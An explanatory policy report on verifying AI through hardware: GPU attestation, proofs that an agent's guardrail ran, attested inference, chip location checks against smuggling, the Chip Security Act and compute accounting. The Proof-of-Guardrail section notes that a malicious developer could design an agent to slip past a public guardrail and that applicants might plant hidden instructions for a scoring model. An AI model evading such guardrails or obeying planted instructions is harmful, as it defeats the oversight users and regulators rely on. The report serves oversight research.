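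At startup, the operator turns on confidential mode, the GPU boots, and the driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a temporary key for their messages. Attestation comes next, and the GPU runs programs only if it succeeds. The owner of a secret model can also make access to the model depend on attestation. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs), the model arrives encrypted, and a service called a key broker releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, so a machine with the wrong software can't read the model.

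This is a mild form of enforcement, since it ties the use of a model to an approved environment. It resembles the registered instances that Gomes proposes for the most capable open-weight models. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest to lock weights to approved hardware. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

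Confidential mode reduces speed, though only slightly on recent chips. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its own test, NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, at fourteen combinations of request length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen combinations reached the advertised 98%. A few per cent is a small loss for a company that wants to protect its model, but if a regulator required confidential mode across a whole industry, making up the loss would take a noticeable amount of extra hardware.

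NVIDIA built these protections to defend customers against the owner of the machine. They cover software attacks and basic physical ones, such as using a device to record traffic between chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks and hosts that cut the power.

Under a safety rule, the regulator doubts the deployer, who may own both the machine and the software on it. Isolation still helps, because the deployer can't change the measured program without changing the measurement. But the deployer decides whether to turn on confidential mode. Attestation alone can provide evidence only about machines whose operators take part, so a regulator would need some consequence for a missing report.

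Confidential mode also makes hidden training runs harder to detect. It disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, but an inspector looking for hidden training runs would want the same information. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and leaves the counters available, but it is meant for tuning software. Anyone who wanted both proof of which software a chip is running and a record of its work would have to resolve this conflict.

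### From one chip to a rack

Large models run on many GPUs at once, but confidential computing on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 at first fully protected only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode for eight H100 or H200 GPUs, with attestation of both the GPUs and the switches between them. To preserve speed, that mode does not encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so someone who could tap that connection could in principle read the data.

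Blackwell was supposed to close this gap, but software support arrived after the hardware. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes still listed a limit of one B200 per confidential virtual machine, even though the August 2025 white paper described an eight-GPU mode with encrypted NVLink. A user confirmed a working system of eight B200s after a later driver release, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* By July 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption on its B200 and B300 systems.

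The newest generation extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain containing 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the connections between them. Vera Rubin is in production, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA also extended support to the previous generation's rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems.

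The October announcement also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which protects software running directly on a dedicated server, without a virtual machine. It lets a model's developer manage all the software on a rented machine while keeping the cloud company out. NVIDIA aims it at frontier model developers who want to use other companies' data centres.

The claim that GPU confidential computing can't handle work spread over several chips is therefore out of date, but not every combination of hardware is ready to use. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists hardware validated for confidential containers, includes H100, H200 and B200 GPUs but no Rubin system or full rack. The supported configurations also require particular Intel or AMD processors, and every GPU on the machine has to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. Someone assessing a real installation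 should start from a list like this one instead of the product page.

A frontier training run also spans many racks. A run on 7,200 GPUs would fill a hundred NVL72 racks. NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt traffic between racks, but encryption alone doesn't show that a hundred separately attested racks were working on one job, or that no other machines contributed. A verifier would have to collect each rack's attestation report and establish how the racks were connected. Verification is much easier when serving a model, because one copy of a large model can often fit within a rack.

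### Proof that a guardrail ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use confidential computing to prove that a safeguard was on, whereas most work on the technology tries to keep something secret. They consider a developer who runs an AI agent as an online service and claims to check its responses with a well-known guardrail. Users can't confirm this, because the developer won't publish the agent, whose instructions are a trade secret, and there may be no auditor whom everyone trusts.

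The proposed solution is a wrapper, a public program that contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer loads the wrapper into a trusted execution environment, and the hardware measures it. After that, the developer loads the private agent, which the wrapper treats as a secret input. Because the measurement doesn't include the agent, the developer can change the agent without publishing anything. Any change to the wrapper or guardrail changes the measurement.

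A measurement alone would show that the guardrail had loaded, but not that it had processed a particular response. The wrapper therefore asks for a new report for each request and includes a hash of the request and response. In symbols:

m = Hash(f)

d = Hash(x, r)

σ = Sign(m, d)

Here f is the wrapper, x the user's request, r the response and σ the signed report. The hash d ties the report to this response, and m ties it to this wrapper. Anyone can read the wrapper's source code, so a user can confirm that it produces d only for responses that have been through the guardrail.

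Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people on its owner's behalf. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, a trusted execution environment from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The two guardrails they tested were Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches. The checks caught all 210 simulated attempts to tamper with the guardrail's code, the report or the response.

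Across four measurements, the enclave increased running time by 25% to 38%. Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, although the four figures average about 30%. Producing a response in the harmful-content test took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, running Llama Guard took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and a fact check took about 20 seconds instead of 16. Generating the report added another tenth of a second, and checking it took the user about five milliseconds.

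The cost rose more sharply, from about one cent an hour to 19 cents, or 18.5 times as much, because the enclave has to hold the entire program in memory and so needs a larger machine. The ratio overstates the burden, since the baseline was a very small server. Running the larger machine all month would cost about $140, which is affordable for a business but perhaps not for a hobbyist.

These figures are for a wrapper on an ordinary processor, not for an AI model on a confidential GPU. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran at OpenAI, and the team reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various model providers. The report shows which classifier the wrapper requested, but whether that classifier answered depends on outside companies. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those companies.

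Xie and colleagues study this kind of intermediary, a router that decrypts each request before sending it on, so a dishonest operator could read the request or change the answer. Their system, AEGIS, moves the part of the router that handles messages into an enclave, and the user's software sends nothing until it has checked the enclave's measurement. In tests, four kinds of attack by a router's operator worked on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. AEGIS does not protect against a dishonest model provider. For that, the provider would have to attest its own machines too.

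### One request, from question to checked report

Suppose a user wants to know whether a company has cut its dividend and asks a financial-news agent protected in this way.

1. Before the conversation, the developer has started the wrapper in an enclave and loaded the private agent into it. The user, or someone the user trusts, has compiled the published wrapper and noted the measurement it should have.
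2. The user sends the question and asks for proof.
3. Inside the enclave, the wrapper passes the question to the agent, which searches the news and drafts an answer. The wrapper runs the guardrail on the draft, which passes.
4. The wrapper hashes the question and the answer together. The enclave platform signs a report containing this hash and the wrapper's measurement.
5. The user receives the answer and the report. Software on the user's own device checks the signature with AWS's published certificate, compares the measurement with the expected one, and hashes the question and answer again to see whether the result matches.

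The hashes would differ if the developer had edited the answer after the guardrail approved it, and the measurement would differ if the developer had removed a line from the guardrail. A report from another conversation would also fail, because it would contain the hash of a different question.

But if the agent got the dividend wrong and the guardrail missed the mistake, the signature would still be valid, and the measurement and hash would still match. The user would have a false answer, along with proof that a fact-checker had run.

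### The right code can still be bad code

Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether the code is good or produced the right result in a given case. Xie and colleagues describe this as "code identity, not benignity". NVIDIA says its own product "does not certify a workload by itself".

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught just over half of the unsafe material. They also point out that a guardrail has to be public for users to check it, which lets a malicious developer study it and design an agent that gets past it. A valid report could then make a dangerous agent look trustworthy. They propose that researchers and users agree on which guardrails are good enough, and that verifiers accept proofs only for those.

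Someone therefore has to examine the code, and the measurement has to correspond to the code they examined. Compiling the same source code on two computers often gives slightly different programs with different hashes, so an auditor who has read the source may still have to trust the developer to supply the expected measurement. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the auditor can compile the source and get exactly the measurement in the attestation report.

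A smaller program is easier to examine. The part of AEGIS that handles users' messages has 851 lines of code. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two commercially available AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. The pilot was small and used planted errors, but it suggests that ordinary users may eventually be able to have such code audited for themselves. Nobody can audit a large language model in the same way by reading its weights, which is one reason to keep the measured safeguard separate from the model.

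The measurement may also leave out software that matters. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the private agent runs in the same enclave as the wrapper, and a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only written instructions that can't run as code. That would be safer but would rule out agents that need custom software.

Attestation on NVIDIA's GPUs normally happens once, at startup. If someone later exploits a flaw in the running program, the measurement still correctly records what was loaded at startup but no longer describes what the machine is doing. Jin and colleagues request a new report with each response, which shows that the enclave is still running and ties it to that response. But each report repeats the startup measurement.

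If a rule requires a guardrail to always be on, the largest gap is that a report covers only one machine and, at best, one response. It cannot show that the deployer isn't running another copy of the model without a guardrail. Closing this gap would require an inventory of the deployer's machines or control over where the model's decryption key goes.

Even so, a narrow proof can be useful where the main worry is a secret substitution. Bicakci imagines a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the model it had approved and didn't alter the application.

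In Bicakci's design, the enclave signs a record that links hashes of the original application and a cleaned-up version, measurements of the model and scoring rules, and the resulting scores. The cleaning removes hidden instructions that an applicant might have planted for the model. It happens outside the enclave, but an auditor can repeat it and check the result against the recorded hashes. An appeals board could then rule out a switched model or a changed score without learning how the model works. Bias tests and human reviewers would still be needed to judge whether the scoring was fair.

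### What providers offer

Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and attested inference would let a customer confirm that an answer came from a particular model in a particular trusted execution environment. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari looked for attested inference in four large providers' products, using their documents as of 22 May 2026.

None of the four companies offered confidential inference through the interface that customers use to call a model. Google Cloud sells confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, but didn't extend them to requests to models hosted on its Vertex AI platform. AWS has Nitro Enclaves, but didn't use them for requests to its model service, Bedrock. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference as a product at Anthropic or OpenAI. Customers could rent the hardware and build the service themselves, but they couldn't get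 an attestation report when calling a hosted model.

Ansari rates attested inference as near-term, meaning the technology exists and would need roughly two to three years of integration or expansion. According to Ansari, the obstacle is that providers have not chosen to build it into their products. This matters for legislation because a legal requirement can change a company's priorities much more easily than it can produce a missing technology.

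A certificate for each answer is further off. It would tie the answer to the request, the exact weights and the state of the trusted execution environment, and anyone could check it. Ansari rates it as needing research and development, or roughly five to ten years. Proof-of-Guardrail's reports already cover the request, the response and the guardrail, but not the model. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but those signatures only let the provider recognise its own output, so an outsider still can't use them to check which model produced an answer.

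The ratings come mainly from one person's reading of product documents. A second rater independently assessed seven of the study's twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, reasoning that it mostly repackages OpenAI's models. That omission may matter because Bicakci describes a confidential inference service on Azure with a public list of the approved model, software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). The finding therefore applies most safely to the four providers Ansari examined.

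More hardware has become available since May. According to Sina, Google Cloud extended its support to machines with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, and the model developer Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing. This makes attested inference easier to build, but customers of a hosted model benefit only if the provider passes the attestation reports on to them.

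Readiness also depends on who needs the evidence and whose behavior it is meant to verify. Ansari considered four kinds of adversary (the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who retrains the model), each at three levels of capability. Attested inference gave adequate protection in two of the twelve combinations, partial in six and inadequate in one. It was irrelevant to the other three. The estimate of two to three years is therefore for a product that customers could buy, and a regulator facing a determined opponent would need considerably more than that product.

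### What a sovereign customer gains

In *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, Rajwade (2026), an architect at Google Cloud, presents attestation as a way for governments to control their AI systems. Rajwade argues that trust in AI should start in the chip, because attackers and administrators can change software. The paper describes a cluster that must produce a signed report before it receives any work. The report covers the firmware, the state of the protected environment and a hash of the model's weights. If everything matches a known-good state, Rajwade considers the infrastructure "sovereign".

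A health ministry that rents foreign servers could use this to check that they had loaded the software it approved before it sent any patient records. It could also run its own key broker to keep its data and any model it owned unreadable to the cloud company. A contract can forbid the company's staff to look at the records, but hardware encryption makes it much harder for them to do so. It would also make it much harder for the company to hand over readable data if a foreign court ordered it to.

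In NVIDIA's reference design for running a company's private model on a customer's premises, however, the model's provider controls the decryption keys, which protects the model from the customer. The customer controls which inputs, outputs and usage records may pass. If the ministry used a foreign company's model in this way, the model couldn't start until that company released a key, and the ministry couldn't inspect the weights.

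Attestation also leaves the customer dependent on the chip's maker. In Rajwade's account, the customer checks the report against the manufacturer's public key. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, places the secret key in each one, signs the firmware and publishes the values that the firmware should match. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which versions of firmware and drivers work with confidential mode. A customer can run a verifier locally instead of using NVIDIA's online service, but the verifier would still compare NVIDIA's signature and firmware with NVIDIA's own reference values.

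Newer systems concentrate this trust further. A server with Hopper GPUs needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own root of trust, so at least two chip companies are involved. In Vera Rubin, NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the main processors. Rajwade sees Google's control of everything in its own AI systems, from the chips to the network, as a strength. That control makes security easier to engineer, but it also means that the company hosting a customer's data vouches for its own hardware.

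Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues, similarly depends on AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Trusting AWS is sensible for a user who mainly distrusts a small developer. But a government worried about American cloud companies would gain little from the system, because AWS signs the evidence.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative to trusting hardware. They can show that a stated computation produced a given answer without revealing the model, and anyone can check them without a chip company's signature. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models. For large language models, Ansari says the extra time and computation would be orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable, and Bicakci also considers the method impractical for routine use. For now, a country that wants attested AI has to choose a chip maker to trust.

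## Checking where a chip is

The signing key that lets a chip report which software it has loaded can also help show where the chip is. A ban on using chips outside approved countries is the closest to working in practice of the rules that hardware might support. Enforcing it does not require interpreting what the chip is computing, recent chips would probably need only new software, and in December 2026 the US Congress was preparing to vote on a law that would require checks on exported chips.

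Location checks would support existing export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces these controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and some visits to buyers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

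### How many chips go missing

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the report *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

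The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that the true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90% is hidden.

AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through a single Indian pharmaceutical company.

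The way companies sell chips makes diversion easier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world. NVIDIA and server makers are not liable for a later resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips, though they can't legally ignore warning signs. BIS is also short of money. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave a gap.

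### Measuring distance by time

Delay-based verification, also known as ping-based verification, estimates how far away a chip is from the time it takes to reply to a message. The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

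As in attestation, the random number rules out a reply prepared in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from this chip and not from another device closer to the landmark. Because a signal can't exceed the speed of light, the time then sets a maximum distance. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2

Here d is the distance in kilometres and t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

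If the landmark is in Tokyo, a circle of that size covers most of Japan and a corner of South Korea. It stops just short of China, whose nearest point is roughly 1,100 km away. But light travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than through glass. To set a limit that no type of connection could beat, a verifier would have to widen the circle to 1,500 km, which takes in part of north-eastern China. Ruling out China would then require a reply within about 7 milliseconds.

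Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment holds messages briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the landmark, the cable is 450 km long, and the equipment and signing add 2 milliseconds. The round trip takes 6.5 milliseconds, so the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 650 km. That limit is correct but more than twice the real distance. Congestion can only slow replies, so the verifier can repeat the exchange several times and keep the shortest result.

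A second landmark narrows the area. If the chip is within 650 km of one landmark and within 500 km of another, and the landmarks are 900 km apart, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. That overlap is 250 km wide, measured along the line between the landmarks. Each further landmark can shrink the area if it is close enough to the chip to get a quick reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km. It also warns that deciding where to put the landmarks is difficult.

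The precision a regulator needs depends on what it has to show. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still has several unsolved parts, from the easier problem of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. For a chip in Singapore, almost 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, even a loose limit on the reply time is enough. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds.

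For the easier problem, IAPS thinks software alone would probably be enough and that the system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. By comparison, the shipment of chips to Russia alone was worth 300 times as much. The estimate doesn't include paying investigators to follow up when a chip fails a check.

### What a failed check means

GPS is far more precise than delay-based verification, with typical errors of 3 to 100 metres. But the chip has to work out its own position and report it, and IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can fake the satellite signals. GPS also works poorly inside data centres. Other methods infer a position from nearby phone masts, wireless networks or internet addresses, but these signals and records are also easy to falsify.

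With delay-based verification, an owner who delays a reply only makes the chip seem further away. This is the method's main strength, because a smuggler needs the chip to seem closer to an approved site than it is. That strength depends on the signing key staying secret, the firmware being genuine, and how the verifier converts time into distance. A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming that messages travel at the usual speed for a given route, but an unusually fast connection would then make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS considers the method still open to manipulation by moderately and highly capable adversaries, but expects it to dissuade most others from trying.

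A smuggled chip would reply too slowly to every approved landmark or not reply at all, so the check would probably not reveal where it is. Honest owners' chips also fail to reply sometimes, for instance because of a network fault, a repair or a security policy that keeps a data centre off the internet. If an exporter had 500,000 chips abroad and 1% of them missed a check for harmless reasons, it would have to explain 5,000 cases. A whole shipment that stops replying at once is much stronger evidence of smuggling than a single chip that does, and IAPS expects that regulators would prefer to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company.

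Chips that smugglers divert before anyone installs them may never reply to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method offers little visibility during shipping and storage. To notice such a chip, the verifier needs a register showing that it exists, who bought it and when it should have come online. US authorities have also secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

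### Comparing the methods

The CSET team compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and delay-based verification. The team judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

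The team then simulated the cost of the two successful methods and the number of diverted chips each would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This strongly supports using delay-based verification for routine checks, though the result covers only the conditions the team chose to vary. Feldgoise told Tavenner that delay-based verification still has "serious limitations" and recommended keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious cases. Feldgoise also expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but calls the size of that effect unknowable.

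Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, ask which methods could be ready in about a year. They list ten, six of them for checking location, and rate how effective each would be. Their ratings mostly agree with CSET's findings.

| Method | CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four | High |
| Delay-based verification | Meets all four | High |
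| Having owners send in chips for inspection | Falls short on security | High |
| Video inspection | Falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | Fall short on security | Not rated |
| GPS and network-based methods | Fall short on security | Not rated |
| Tracing export documents | Not among the methods compared | Low |

The clearest disagreement is about having owners send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald envision random requests at short notice, which would give a dishonest owner little time to get a chip back from another country. That may explain their higher rating. They class the method as novel, so no export-control agency has experience with it that could settle the disagreement.

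Physical inspection can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server company, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies of the servers after the real ones had left for China. The copies carried manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could miss this, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and that the people present are who they say they are.

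A timed, signed reply would help in such a case, because a dummy server has no chip to produce one. The two methods therefore work better together. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay-based checks all the time, adding video inspections at intervals, and sending inspectors to high-risk sites or wherever something looks wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would have had to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

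The act has since become part of the annual bill that authorises US defence spending. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for the 2027 fiscal year. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House of Representatives could vote that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control measures in the text. As of 9 December, the bill was due before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers.

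*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed in June to add a full version of the act to the defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the details since, but the June version shows how such a law would work. It would apply to exported chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not to chips inside the United States.

The June version defines a chip security mechanism broadly, and it need not be a function of the chip. Four kinds would qualify:

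- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable;
- delay-based verification through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method or combination that the department decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

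The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but no hardware signs them, and a company would be vouching for its own chips. To use this option, a company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

If the bill keeps its June deadlines and becomes law at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have 210 days, until late July 2027, to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require. It would have to propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exported chips would also need a mechanism within that year. The department would then look for improvements, with a first report due two years after the law takes effect. Making any improvements compulsory could take another two years, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

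Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill of May 2025 had allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, also objects that the act does not specify that its "periodic" inspections should be random or at short notice. The Super Micro case supports that objection, because staging a site for inspectors takes preparation.

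The reporting duty also became weaker. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 said the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The June version says only that the rule "may" include this duty. Companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, which is sensible because many failures could be harmless. Evidence of tampering would count as a reportable failure. If the department left the duty out, this rule would not require a company to tell anyone when it discovered that its chips had stopped responding.

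The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, stresses that companies would hold the location data and agencies would get no live feed. That is how the system would normally work, but the June version would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies throughout the supply chain to supply the information. Rehman would make that record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty.

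The June version rules out kill switches and any requirement for physical changes to hardware. The act would mainly produce leads for investigators. It covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. Those probably include most of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate.

Some of the act's supporters also think location checks could make exports easier. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025) suggested testing anti-diversion software on chips bound for Malaysia and giving those shipments faster customs clearance. Under the June version, the department would recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with a security mechanism. An incentive like this could matter more than a penalty to an honest buyer, who otherwise gains nothing from proving where its chips are.

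### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

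One politician's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, especially when that politician wants the bill to pass. Better evidence that the basic method works comes from *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that mentions a demonstration of delay-based verification on NVIDIA's H100 chips. "Untested" is therefore too strong for the method itself, but a demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how a worldwide system would handle outages, uncooperative owners and deliberate attacks.

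NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA is now making the tool compulsory for foreign cloud companies, so it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for them.

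That still leaves out the buyers who matter most for export controls. A cloud company that wants to keep buying from NVIDIA has good reason to install the tool and leave it running, but a smuggler's customer has already bought its chips through an intermediary and won't volunteer for monitoring. CSET found that inventory management tools fall short on security, which is a reason for caution about Fleet Intelligence too, at least until outsiders can test how it establishes a chip's location and how well it resists falsification.

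Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities, and making sense of their locations would take a great deal of infrastructure and international cooperation. This is a reasonable objection to tracking every chip in real time, but the June version of the act requires less. It accepts audits and company statements as alternatives to electronic checks, and it lets the Commerce Department set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

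The flexibility addresses much of the complaint about feasibility, but if the department lets most companies rely on their own statements, the act will be easy to comply with and will reveal little about smuggling. CSET's advice would prevent this by letting companies choose only among methods that meet all four criteria, which at present are physical inspections and delay-based verification.

### A known location and an unknown user

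Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in a server in Singapore. It might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster that an intermediary with ties to China controls. The chip would reply to a landmark with the same signature and delay in both cases, because its user can be anywhere with an internet connection. Renting chips abroad is an obvious alternative to smuggling for a company in China that can't import them.

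The US government has started to regulate remote access separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers at higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this licence requirement. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the negotiated defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

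These rules depend on evidence about people and companies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters check company records for hidden owners before a sale. Since these checks can't monitor what a buyer does with the chips afterwards, Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate both measures as moderately effective.

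The customer's purpose is even harder to establish. An exporter can compare the declared use with the customer's known line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald give this method their lowest rating for effectiveness. A drug company with a real laboratory and need for computing power could rent chips in an approved country under its own name, then train a much larger or more dangerous model than it had declared. It would pass both the location check and the identity check.

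## Checking what computing power was used for

Detecting that a company trained a much larger model than it declared requires evidence about the computation itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two checks. The first is whether the owner used its chips as declared and whether the declared uses follow the rule. The second is whether any large computation went undeclared, either on known chips or at a hidden site.

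An owner could accurately declare nine training runs and omit a tenth run, so verification has to include a search for undeclared runs as well as checks on the declared ones. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Much smaller jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margins of error of most of their methods.

### Adding up the computation

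Computation accounting compares the work that a set of chips did with the work their owner declared. The total is:

C = S × U × T × N

Here S is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, U is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the chips reach), T is the active time in seconds and N is the number of chips.

Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

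C = 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector can count the chips, and electricity meters on the servers can show how long the chips were active. The manufacturer's data sheet lists their peak speed. A manufacturer helping the owner might misstate that speed, but the verifier could compare the chips with ones it already knows.

Utilisation is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If a treaty limited training runs to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the run above would be slightly over the limit at 40% utilisation but under it at 35%, because the same chips would have done only 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

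Underestimating utilisation can also leave room for hidden work. Suppose the owner declares a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the verifier assumes 30% utilisation. At that rate the run would keep all 10,000 chips busy for the full 90 days, so it appears to account for all of the cluster's time. If the chips actually reach 40%, the run takes only about 67 days. The whole cluster is then free for more than three weeks, long enough for another 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

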